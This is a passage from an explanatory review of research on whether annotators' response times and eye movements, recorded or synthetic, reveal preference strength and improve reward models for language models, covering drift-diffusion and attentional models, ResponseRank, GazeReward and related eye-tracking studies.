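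The researchers could estimate a drift from almost any data, so they test whether the model fits the recorded times. They simulate many decisions with the estimated drift and boundary, then compare the whole distribution of simulated times with the recorded one. If they compared only averages, a constant boundary would pass the test however much $p(t)$ changed over time. The ratio of mean choice to mean time uses only averages, so it can't reveal when the model is wrong.

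The boundary must also be the same for every pair, and the drifts must add up across pairs. If the drift is 1 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C, it must be 1.5 for A over C.

Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues tried their test on simulated data. The test should wrongly reject the correct model 5% of the time. With 1,000 answers to one question, it did so 4–8% of the time when they compared few time intervals and up to 11% when they compared more. With 250 answers and the most flexible boundary, it did so 17% of the time. A flexible boundary also made a wrong model harder to reject. When the simulated person was equally likely to answer at any moment, the test always rejected the model with a constant boundary but rejected the one with the most flexible boundary only 28% of the time.

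No annotator will compare the same two chatbot answers 250 times, so a developer can't run this test on an ordinary preference dataset. Reading the answers also adds non-decision time to each response. The researchers can extend their formulas to handle this time if it is fixed, but they conjecture that if it varies randomly, it can't be separated from the boundary without assumptions about the boundary's shape.

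### Ranking answers within a group

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that a faster answer tends to mean a stronger preference within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It does not model the decision process. It uses only the order of response times within each group, so an answer delayed 24 hours by an interruption counts just as the slowest in its group.

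They illustrate the method with four comparisons from one group:

| Comparison | Choice | Response time | Preference strength in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first option | 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| 2 | first option | 1.7 s | 1.0 |
| 3 | second option | 1.7 s | 0.9 |
| 4 | second option | 2.3 s | 0.5 |
| Anchor | none | none | 0 |

The reward model predicts each strength as the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the rejected one. Training adjusts these predictions to match the order of the response times. The anchor is an artificial entry that always comes last with a strength of 0. Without it, the model could get the order right while giving the rejected options higher rewards. (Exact ties go into separate rankings, so the two times of 1.7 seconds would have to differ slightly.)

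Training raises the probability of the observed rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. The model builds a ranking by drawing entries one at a time without replacement, and an entry of strength $s$ is drawn next with probability proportional to $e^s$. With the strengths in the table, comparison 1 has a 41% chance of coming first. Comparison 2 then has a 35% chance of coming next, comparison 3 has a 48% chance after that, and comparison 4 has a 62% chance of beating the anchor. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these, 4.3%. If all the strengths were 0, each of the 120 possible orders would have a probability of 0.8%.

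When a group contains only one comparison and the anchor, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Developers can therefore mix comparisons with and without response times.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on small simulated datasets of 50 comparisons, divided into five groups with different answering speeds. Using response times and only 61–83% of the comparisons, ResponseRank matched a model trained on all the choices without response times. The gains were smallest when the drift-diffusion model generated the answers, because the times were then noisiest. In that simulation, accuracy on new choices rose from 76.3% to 77.7%, and the correlation between true and estimated preference strengths rose from 0.50 to 0.56.

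Bad response times reduced accuracy more than good ones improved it. In the same simulation, accuracy was 76.3% from choices alone, but only 69.9% when the researchers put everyone in a single group and 67.2% when they shuffled the response times at random.

### What happened with real response times

Unlike most preference datasets, MultiPref includes response times. It contains 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four annotators from a pool of 227. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly selected judgment per pair and scored them on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, and its successor RewardBench 2. They repeated everything 30 times with different training and test data.

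For response time, they compared only judgments by the same annotator on texts of similar length. They also limited each ranking to two comparisons, since short rankings had proved more robust to noise. The table shows the average scores:

| What determined the rankings | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking, choices only | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
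| Annotator's own "slight" or "clear" | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement between the four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

On RewardBench 2, ranking by response time was no better than ranking at random, and both scored about five points lower than using no ranking. Using agreement between annotators raised the score by 3.0 points, and a model trained on it matched the choice-only score with about 30% fewer pairs. The method can therefore work on chatbot data if the measure of preference strength is good enough.

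Measuring agreement, however, requires four people per pair, so it can't replace a signal that developers could collect from a single annotator. Agreement also differs from the strength of one person's preference, since four people can agree on a trivial improvement. The extra judgments alone don't explain the gain, though. When the researchers used agreement to set target probabilities in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

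Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's procedure made its response times unreliable. Annotators also judged which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless, said how strong their preference was, and justified their choices. The recorded time includes all of these tasks, so a person with a clear preference might even have taken longer because they had more to write.

The correlations fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that reading took up most of the time. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of +0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement. When the researchers also grouped the texts by length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. Annotators agreed slightly less about longer texts, so part of the weak link between response time and agreement came from length.

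Finer groups also leave fewer comparisons to rank. With 32 length categories per annotator, 42% of the comparisons were alone in their group, up from 2% with no length categories.

### How to find out what went wrong

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying datasets with simpler procedures, such as a forced choice between two answers. The clearest test would be to give the same pairs to two randomly selected groups of annotators, one with MultiPref's full questionnaire and one with a single choice. The software would record the time of the choice separately from any other answers. If the extra questions were the cause, speed should predict agreement better in the single-choice group. If it didn't, reading time would be the most likely cause, and repeating the experiment with short texts would help confirm this.

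Agreement between annotators is also a poor measure of how strongly one person prefers an answer, because that person may feel strongly about an answer that divides everyone else. Asking the same people to compare the same pairs again a few weeks later would show whether they repeat their fast choices more often than their slow ones.

Later work on recorded times is more encouraging, but none of it uses comparisons of chatbot answers. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, annotators answered one yes-or-no question at a time and took longer over the judgments on which they disagreed. This gives some support to simpler procedures, although the annotators were applying a scoring rubric, not expressing a preference. Echenique and colleagues also found a benefit in their test on pooled choices between money now and money later, but the participants had very little to read.

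*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measured how much a single response time reveals in an even simpler task. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, and a response time carried only 0.035 bits about it, so a developer would have to combine many response times even under these nearly ideal conditions.

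*Attention Limited Reward Learning* also notes that annotation platforms typically already record response times and could release them. Releasing them would make tests on chatbot answers much cheaper, if the platforms recorded when the annotator made the choice, not just when they submitted the whole form.

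## Do people look longer at what they prefer, or prefer what they look at longer?

People probably do both, and they also look at an option once they have decided on it. All three effects make people spend more time looking at the option they choose. A long look at the chosen option is evidence of a strong preference only if the preference caused the look. If the look helped cause the choice, it is a reason to trust the choice less.

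### Measuring gaze

A response time is a single number, while an eye-tracker records where a person is looking many times a second. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded 250 positions a second while people compared pairs of AI-generated images. At the start of each session, the person looked at nine known points to calibrate the software that converted views of their eyes into screen positions. The average error was 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres. This is accurate enough to tell which of two images someone is looking at, but not to separate neighbouring lines of ordinary text.

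Software then groups the positions into fixations. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted a fixation whenever the eyes stayed within one degree for at least a tenth of a second, and assigned each one to the left image, the right image or the text prompt above them. From the fixations they calculated how long a person looked at each image, how many times they returned to it and how many times they switched between the two.

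Researchers also need a rule for gaps in the recording. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) studied choices between two snacks. If the tracker lost someone's eyes between two looks at the same snack, they counted the gap as time spent looking at that snack. If the gap fell between looks at different snacks, they discarded it.

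### The gaze cascade

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, showed people two faces, asked which was more attractive, and aligned the gaze recordings to the key press that marked each choice. At first people looked at both faces equally. Over roughly the last second before the key press, their gaze shifted towards the face they were about to choose, which they ended up looking at up to 83% of the time. The researchers called this the gaze cascade and explained it as a feedback loop in which people look at what they like and looking makes them like it more, until the preference is strong enough to trigger a choice.

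The shift was weaker when people had to pick the rounder face, which suggested that it was related to liking. It was also larger when the two faces were about equally attractive, perhaps because gaze mattered more when people had little else to base their choice on. But each version of the task had only five participants, and later work casts doubt on the idea that the cascade is specific to preferences. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* cites several experiments in which people's gaze shifted in the same way during purely perceptual judgments, and one in which people had to pick the item they *didn't* want and still looked more at the one they picked.

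A feedback loop between looking and liking can't explain that last result. According to *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults*, a rival explanation is that people look more at whatever is relevant to their task, whether or not the task is about liking. Gaze would then show which option best fits the question they are answering. *The Tell-Tale Look* points out that the item a shopper likes may not be the one they plan to buy.

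### The attentional drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model described earlier, it makes no difference where a person looks. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel changed one thing. In their attentional drift-diffusion model, the option that the person is not looking at counts for only a fraction $\theta$ of its value:

$$\text{drift while looking at A} = d\,(r_A - \theta r_B)$$
$$\text{drift while looking at B} = d\,(\theta r_A - r_B)$$

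Here $d$ is a constant that sets the speed. If $\theta$ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model reduces to the ordinary one. If $\theta$ is 0, the person ignores whatever they aren't looking at.

Suppose A is worth 4, B is worth 3 and $\theta$ is 0.3. Leaving out $d$, the drift is 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 while the person looks at A, and 1.2 − 3 = −1.8 while they look at B. If they spend 35% of the time looking at A and the rest looking at B, the average drift is 0.35 × 3.1 − 0.65 × 1.8, or about −0.09. The tally therefore tends towards B, although A is worth more.

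The next table adds the chance of choosing A, using the speed and noise that Krajbich, Armel and Rangel estimated and treating the average drift as if it were constant.

| Share of gaze on A | Average drift | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | −0.09 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 66% |
| 65% | 1.39 | 80% |

The data came from the 39 hungry students whose snack choices Fudenberg and colleagues later used to study falling boundaries. When Krajbich, Armel and Rangel pooled everyone's choices, the best-fitting $\theta$ was 0.3, a discount of 70%, which is the figure other researchers usually quote. But when they fitted the model to each person separately, $\theta$ averaged 0.52 (standard deviation 0.3) and was below 1 for 35 of the 39. At 0.52, a person who spends 35% of the time looking at A would still tend to choose A. The average drift would turn towards B only if they spent less than about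 27% of the time looking at A.

The pooled estimate of $\theta$ also makes limited use of the gaze data. The researchers fitted it to choices and response times, using simulated looks whose lengths they drew at random from the recordings. The fitted model then reproduced many of the patterns in the real gaze data. People usually chose the snack they had looked at last unless they had rated it much lower than the other. With ratings held constant, they were more likely to choose a snack the longer they had looked at it. People who looked left first more often also chose the left snack more often, with a correlation of 0.38.

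Krajbich, Armel and Rangel tested a model in which people look longer at whichever option is currently ahead, so that preference drives gaze. The model could reproduce the link between gaze time and choice, but only by predicting more separate looks than people actually made. They concluded that their data alone couldn't establish that gaze affects choice.

### Experiments that control where people look

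Researchers have to control people's gaze to test whether it affects preference. Shimojo and colleagues showed two faces alternately on the left and right of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300. After six repetitions, people chose the longer-shown face 59% of the time. There was no significant effect when they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen or pick the rounder face. *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time* reports a successful replication, with 57% choosing the longer-shown face as the one they preferred and 49.9% choosing it as the rounder one.

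Armel and Rangel, who helped develop the attentional model, had used the same timing in 2008 with snacks, posters and foods that most people find unpleasant, such as Spam and baby food. An appealing item was 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to be chosen with the longer showings than with the shorter ones, although one of the two food results was only marginally significant. An unpleasant food was 7 points *less* likely to be chosen. The model predicts this reversal because it discounts the value of the option a person isn't looking at, which makes an unpleasant option seem less bad.

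These figures compare long showings with short ones, so the shift away from 50% is half as large, at about 4 to 6 points, which is close to the average in the literature. *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2020) combined 18 published and unpublished articles and found that people chose the option that the attention manipulation favoured 53.3% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 52.4% to 54.3%. Part of the variation in results came from how the experimenters manipulated attention. The journal version of the meta-analysis (2022) calls the evidence "mixed and highly contended".

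One of the more contested methods controls when people have to answer, not where they look. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tracked people's eyes as they considered moral questions and used their gaze to time the prompt for an answer. Critics suspected that the resulting bias was an artefact of the design, but *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* reports that it reappeared with an adjusted set of questions. Even so, this method can't settle whether looking at an answer causes people to prefer it. If people look towards the answer they are leaning to at that moment, a prompt timed by gaze will catch them while they lean that way, even if looking has no effect on their choice.

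The effect of gaze on choice therefore seems real but small, and far smaller than a $\theta$ of 0.3 implies. Suppose two snacks are worth 4 each and a person spends 75% of the time looking at one of them, as in the experiments with 900 and 300 milliseconds. The average drift towards that snack is 1.4, and the model predicts that they choose it about 80% of the time. In the experiments, people chose it 53% to 59% of the time. The comparison is rough, since people in these experiments couldn't look back and forth as they liked, but a gap this wide suggests that something else contributes to the link between gaze and choice when people look freely.

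### Does gaze add to value or multiply it?

In the attentional model, gaze multiplies value. A simpler possibility is that the option in view gets a fixed bonus, $\omega$, however good or bad it is:

$$\text{drift while looking at A} = d\,(r_A - r_B + \omega)$$

and the same with $-\omega$ while looking at B. The two versions differ most for pairs that people like a lot. With $\theta$ at 0.3 and two snacks worth 10 each, the drift towards the snack in view is 7. If both are worth 1, it is only 0.7. Multiplication is therefore another possible reason why people choose faster between two excellent options, and it implies that gaze affects those choices more. A fixed bonus has the same effect on both pairs.

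*Gaze Amplifies Value in Decision Making* (Smith and Krajbich, 2019) compares additive and multiplicative accounts of how gaze affects choice, using six eye-tracking datasets with 20 to 45 people each. The total value of the options affected response times in all six datasets and the correlation between gaze and choice in most of them. These results favour the multiplicative account. The pattern was clearer in tasks with many familiar items, such as snacks, than in tasks with a few items whose values people had just learned.

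Losses are a sharper test because the predicted effect of gaze reverses. If both options are worth −4, the one not being looked at counts as only −1.2, so the drift is −2.8, away from the option in view. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026), in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, looked for this reversal in two experiments on lotteries that could only lose money, and didn't find it. People favoured the lottery they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last, about as much as they did with gains. Eum and colleagues suspect that the reversal found in 2008 arose because the foods appeared one at a time, which encourages people to judge each one separately. Participants in the 2026 experiments could compare both lotteries freely, as annotators usually can.

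The simplest multiplicative model can't explain this result. Eum and colleagues think that people measure each option against roughly the worst one available. This makes all the values positive, even among losses, so discounting works as usual. In one experiment they also found a sizeable fixed bonus. When their model included both effects, the average $\theta$ was between 0.72 and 0.83. When it included only discounting, the data from that experiment gave a $\theta$ of about 0.2. An estimate of $\theta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which other effects the model included.

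This dispute affects how to correct choices for gaze. If gaze adds a fixed bonus to an option's value, the correction needs one extra number, but if gaze multiplies the value, it also needs a zero point for the reward function. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the choices the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but in the attentional model it would greatly increase the effect of gaze. If Eum and colleagues are right, the zero point also depends on the set of options, so a correction that works among good chatbot answers could fail among bad ones.

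### Eyes that move after the decision

People make up their minds slightly before they press a key. In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) asked how much of the link between gaze and choice could arise in that gap. Krajbich had helped to create the attentional model they were testing. In their alternative model, gaze does not influence the decision. When the accumulated evidence reaches a boundary, the eyes turn to the chosen option after about 0.35 seconds on average, usually before the key is pressed.

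This is enough to produce a cascade. Suppose the eyes move to the chosen option before the key press in 60% of choices. At the key press, the person is then looking at the chosen option in all of those choices and, by chance, in half of the rest, which makes 80%. The eyes jump suddenly in each choice, but at different moments, so the average over many choices rises smoothly. The alternative also predicts that people's gaze should keep shifting towards the chosen option just after the key press, and for most people it did.

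Zylberberg and colleagues then tested two predictions of the attentional model on snack choices from six earlier studies:

- The last look should predict the choice better when both snacks are well liked, because the discount is then larger. They could check this in four datasets, and it was true in none of them.
- People who choose the snack they rated lower should have looked at it for unusually long, since it would rarely win otherwise. In fact, the difference in gaze time between the chosen and the rejected snack was about the same whichever snack people chose.

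The post-decision model passed both tests, but it assumes that people's eyes are slow to move after a decision, whereas monkeys trained to report a decision by looking need only about 0.1 seconds. It also fails to explain why a longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it, even when they looked at the other one before answering. At least part of the link between looking and choosing must therefore arise before the decision. A model with effects both before and after the decision still got the second prediction wrong, so none of the models tested fits all the data. One possible reason is that the ratings are noisy, so someone who seems to choose the worse snack may have misreported which one they like more.

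### What a long look implies about preference

People may also look at an option *because* it is promising. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, calculated that a person with limited time should look at options whose value seems high but is still uncertain, since there is little point in studying an option they have already ruled out.

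The evidence that people look longer at what they prefer is mixed. In the snack data, people were no more likely to look first at the better snack than at a worse one, and the length of later looks didn't depend on how much they liked the snack they were looking at. Eum and colleagues found that people spent more time looking at the lottery with the higher expected value, but total gaze time includes any looks made after the decision.

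Suppose a user picks image A after spending 70% of the time looking at it. What a developer should conclude depends on the cause:

| Why the user looked more at A | What the long look implies |
|---|---|
| Something else drew their eyes to A, and looking favoured it | The preference for A is weaker than the choice suggests |
| A seemed promising, so they kept inspecting it | The preference for A is probably stronger |
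| They had already decided on A | Nothing beyond the choice itself |

A developer who assumes the wrong cause would adjust the estimated preference in the wrong direction, or adjust it when there was nothing to correct. Ignoring the last second before the answer would remove most of the looks that follow a decision. It wouldn't separate the other two causes, because a person may look longer at A for its quality or its bright colours. Randomising each image's side controls for the habit of looking left first, but not for the effect of the colours.

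### Choosing between AI-generated images

The experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues is closer to an annotator's work than experiments on snack choices are. Thirty people each compared 60 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, and rated their confidence in each choice as low, medium or high. They took 11 seconds per choice on average but looked at the two images for a combined 4.4 seconds. They probably spent much of the rest reading the prompt. An eye-tracker can measure that reading time directly, but a developer who has only the response time must guess it.

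The gaze cascade appeared here too. People divided their gaze evenly between the images until about a second before the key press, when they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained simple statistical models on some participants and tested them on others:

| What the model had to predict | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which image the person chose | Last fixation only | 76% |
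| | All gaze measures | 75% |
| | All gaze measures except the last fixation | 68% |
| | A coin flip | 50% |
| Whether confidence was high | Number of switches between the images | 66% |
| | All gaze measures | 62% |
| | Response time | 58% |
| | Always guessing "not high" | 55% |

Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 68% as a sign that people's gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial. That may be too generous, because people looked at the chosen image for 0.17 seconds longer than the other (2.30 seconds against 2.13), and the cascade in the final second could produce that gap by itself. The totals still include the last fixation, even though it was left out as a separate measure. Repeating the analysis without the final second would show how much of the 68% remains.

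The last fixation is the best predictor of the choice, but it adds little for a developer who has already recorded the choice. The developer wants to know how strong the preference is, and the last fixation helps only if it differs between strong and weak preferences that led to the same choice. If the eyes follow the decision, it won't differ in this way, and someone who picks A while still looking at B has moved their finger before their eyes.

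The attentional model is more promising. With $\theta$ at 0.3, the drift while looking at B favours A only if A is worth more than 3.3 times as much as B, so choosing A while looking at B would suggest a strong preference. The image data give this idea little support. When they pressed the key, people were looking at the chosen image in 78% of low-confidence choices and in 82–84% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The last fixation could still stand in for an unrecorded choice, such as when a user looks at two images and leaves without clicking. But without a key press, it would be unclear when, or even whether, the user had decided.

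Switching between the images is a better candidate because it reflects people's confidence, which the choice itself doesn't reveal. People switched 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high, so uncertain people didn't switch more only because they took longer. But the advantage over response time is smaller than the accuracies suggest. Given one high-confidence choice and one other choice, picked at random, a model ranks them correctly about 70% of the time using switches and 66% using response time. The number of switches also grows with the length of the trial, so the two measures overlap.

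The participants also reported their confidence with a single key press, which costs far less to collect than eye-tracking data. Switching would be worth measuring if it revealed doubts that people don't report, for example by predicting which choices they later reverse among those they reported equal confidence in. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving less weight to choices with many switches when training a reward model, but haven't yet trained one that way.

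## Does eye-tracking improve reward models for language models?

Several teams have found that reward models predict preferences a few percentage points better when given eye-movement data. In most of these experiments, a program predicted the eye movements from the text instead of recording them from the annotators, so the data contained no information about the person who made the choice. Studies of real readers have found weak links between how people read and what they prefer, and none has yet ruled out simpler explanations.

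### What a long look at a word means

Annotators comparing two chatbot answers have to read both, so the time they spend on each depends heavily on its length and difficulty, whereas people comparing two images can look at whichever they like.

A long look is also harder to interpret. An annotator whose eyes stop at "two weeks" in the answer about cooked rice may be interested, confused or alarmed by the error. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) show an annotator who lingered on a bizarre remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" but still chose the answer containing it.

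Researchers use several measures to separate these cases. Suppose someone reading "rice keeps for two weeks in the fridge" looks at "weeks" for 200 milliseconds, looks back at "rice" for 150, returns to "weeks" for 250 and then reads on.

| Measure | Definition | Value for "weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on the word | 200 ms |
| Go-past time | Time from first reaching the word to moving past it, including looks back | 600 ms |
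| Total reading time | All gaze time on the word | 450 ms |
| Number of fixations | Separate fixations on the word | 2 |
| Fixation proportion | Share of readers who look at the word at all | Needs several readers |
| Regressions | Jumps back to earlier text | 1 |

*AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) reviews evidence that grammatical errors tend to lengthen the first fixation and make readers look back immediately, while errors of meaning mostly affect later measures such as total reading time. But readers also slow down and look back when a correct sentence is difficult, and the better answer may be harder to read.

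### How GazeReward adds synthetic gaze

Hardly any preference dataset includes eye movements, because recording them takes equipment and volunteers. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, use synthetic gaze instead. Their method, GazeReward, works as follows:

1. Feed the question and one answer to a gaze predictor, a small neural network trained on recordings of people reading ordinary English. One of the two predictors they tried estimates the total reading time of each word, and the other estimates the first five measures in the table.
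2. Assign these estimates to the reward model's tokens, the words and pieces of words it takes as input. If the predictor splits "astrophotography" into three tokens and the reward model splits it into five, add up the three reading times and divide the total equally among the five.
3. Use a small trainable network to turn each token's estimates into a list of numbers as long as the list that represents the token itself.
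4. Either add the two lists together or place all the gaze lists in front of the text.
5. Train the reward model on people's choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the gaze predictor unchanged.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, OASST1 (conversations written and ranked by volunteers) and HelpSteer2. The table shows how often the reward model scored the preferred answer higher, averaged over three training runs. The gaze columns give results for the best of the versions they tried.

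| Starting model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The reported gains of "over 10%" are relative. The largest is 9 percentage points, on HelpSteer2. Picking the best gaze version makes the method look slightly better than it is, but each of the 30 combinations of dataset, model and gaze version had a higher average than the matching text-only model.

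A bigger worry is that the text-only models performed poorly. They barely beat chance on HelpSteer2, and when Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested the OASST1 models on RewardBench, the text-only versions scored between 41% and 51%, at or below chance. Synthetic gaze raised the Mistral model's score from 41.2% to 60.5%, a large gain from a low base. The choice-only model that Kaufmann and colleagues trained on MultiPref scored 78.4 on the same benchmark, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the training data differed. The gap suggests that synthetic gaze may have compensated for poor training, and a good reward model might gain much less.

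### Why synthetic gaze can't reveal anything about the annotator

Synthetic gaze is computed from the text. If two annotators read the same pair of answers and disagree, the predictor produces the same eye movements for both. It also produces the same eye movements for someone who is appalled by the advice about rice and someone who hardly cares. In symbols, if $X$ is the text, $g(X)$ the synthetic gaze and $Y$ the annotator's choice, then

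$$P(Y \mid X, g(X)) = P(Y \mid X)$$

A perfect reward model that already had the text would therefore gain nothing from synthetic gaze. Real reward models are far from perfect, and synthetic gaze can help them use the text. The gaze predictor has learned which words people generally look at longest, and preference data may not teach this well.

Response time might show that a particular annotator's preference was weak, whereas synthetic gaze could at most help a model guess how strong people's preferences usually are for texts of this kind. A larger model or more comparisons might serve the same purpose.

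*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Galliamov, Titov and Pershin found that gaze features made alignment more efficient while maintaining performance. This is about what one would expect if gaze features help a model find the important words sooner in training.

### Spreading gaze over neighbouring words

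GazeReward assigns each reading time to a single word, but readers also take in text around the point they are looking at. In English, they can pick up useful information from about 3–4 letters to the left and 14–15 to the right. Lee and colleagues, a team at the Korean university KAIST, therefore spread each predicted reading time over neighbouring tokens. A token at distance $d$ from the fixated one receives a share proportional to

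$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

with one value of $\sigma$ for tokens to the left and another for tokens to the right. The reward model learns both values during training. For Llama 3 8B they averaged 0.80 and 3.47. With these values, the first token to the left gets 46% as much as the fixated token, while the fourth token to the right still gets 51%.

Placing the gaze lists in front of the text raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on OASST1 from 68.4% to 74.7%, averaged over six runs. The gap is more than three times its standard error. Adding the gaze lists to the text instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 points.

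The 68.4% figure is for the original GazeReward. Lee and colleagues found that spreading synthetic gaze works better than not spreading it, but they didn't train a text-only model, so their experiment doesn't show how much either version improves on text alone.

The improvement also probably does not come from imitating human reading. For Llama 3 8B, spreading the reading times equally to both sides gave 74.2%, against 74.8% for spreading them unequally, a difference well within the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, the model learned to spread them further to the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes training less sensitive to errors in individual predictions, and this could explain most of the gain.

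Lee and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the precision of the earlier ones. For Llama 3 8B with predicted total reading time placed before the text, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues reported 69.3% on OASST1, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over three runs. Lee and colleagues averaged 69.2%, but with a standard deviation of 4.9 points over six runs. If text-only training varies as much, each three-run average has a standard error of nearly 3 points, which is large compared with the 3.8-point gain originally reported in this setting.

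### What happened when researchers shuffled the gaze

A simple way to check whether gaze matters is to pair each example with eye movements recorded for a different example. If accuracy stays the same, the model wasn't using the information specific to each example's eye movements.

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, ran this check on visual tasks. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched for something in an image. They gave a large AI model the image, the question and a list of where the person had looked, and the model wrote a solution that tied each step to a point in the image. The researchers then trained a smaller model on these solutions and tested it without gaze data.

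| Gaze used to write the training solutions | Accuracy | Match with human gaze (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between examples | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Fixations as optional hints | 65.3% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how much better the points in the model's solutions predict where people looked than a uniform guess does. Shuffling removed this advantage but hardly changed the accuracy. Solutions with a step for every fixation were poor training examples, whether or not the fixations belonged to the image.

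Gaze did slightly better as optional hints, scoring 1.1 points higher than training without gaze. After further training with rewards for correct answers, the models trained with and without the hints both reached 68.8%, but the one trained with hints still pointed at or near the right object more often (84% of the time, compared with 80%).

Sarch and colleagues used gaze recorded from people solving the same problems, which was more likely to be useful than synthetic gaze. Shuffling it could still leave accuracy unchanged, so a rise in a reward model's accuracy isn't enough to show that the model uses the content of the gaze data. However, they weren't predicting preferences, and they shuffled only the version that used every fixation.

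### Recorded readers dwell on the answers that annotators reject

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 readers to find out how people read chatbot answers. They divided 360 questions from OASST1 into eight sets and gave each set to three people, who each judged 30 pairs of answers. The answers averaged 58 words. Readers saw one answer at a time, rated each, and then picked the one they preferred.

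Readers spent longer per word on the rejected answers, whereas with images people look longer at what they choose. The standardised difference in total reading time (the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps) was 0.20. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, always guessing that the answer with the longer time per word was rejected would be right about 58% of the time. For answers on which all three readers agreed, the difference was 0.26, which corresponds to about 60%.

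Even this small effect may not be about preference. The chosen answers were considerably longer, and people may skim long answers, which would lower their average time per word. (The chosen answers also contained longer words, but longer words take more time to read, so this works against the finding.)

The original OASST1 annotators supplied the labels "chosen" and "rejected", not the people whose eyes were tracked, and the researchers averaged the eye-tracking measures over readers of the same text. The result therefore shows how people read answers that others tend to like or dislike, but not whether a reader's eyes reveal that reader's own preference.

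The researchers also ran one of GazeReward's two predictors on the same answers. It reproduced the difference in first fixation duration, but the difference in total reading time shrank from 0.20 to 0.12 and the difference in number of fixations disappeared. On the unanimous answers, none of the three differences was significant. Synthetic gaze therefore misses part of an already weak signal. The predictor was trained on gaze data from people reading ordinary sentences, not judging chatbot answers.

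### How annotators move between two answers

De Langis and colleagues studied a much larger group of 300 annotators, who judged 1,000 pairs, with three annotators per pair. They blurred the text except around the mouse pointer and used the pointer's position as a proxy for gaze. This let people take part from home but made reading slower and less natural.

In 54% of trials, annotators reread something. They reread the answer they went on to choose in 38% of trials and the rejected one in 25%. When they reread anything, they usually returned to the chosen answer last, perhaps as a final check. A check made after the decision, like a late look at a chosen image, adds no information beyond the recorded choice.

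Annotators also skipped more words in the rejected answer than in the chosen one, about 22 compared with 16, and the skipped words were mostly near the end. They seem to have stopped reading many answers partway through. Total time on an answer is therefore a poor guide to how carefully the annotator judged it, because a bad opening can be enough to reject it.

Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while switching between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. A system that only counted how often annotators looked back would confuse confident checking with indecision. Switching between answers is the closest equivalent of switching between images, which predicted low confidence in the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

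These differences are small. Annotators who disagreed took 338 milliseconds per word on average and those who agreed took 315, a gap of 7%. Annotators may also disagree because their tastes differ, even when both are sure of their choice. de Langis and colleagues suggest using such measures to flag unreliable annotations, but they haven't trained a reward model with them.

### A reward model with recorded gaze

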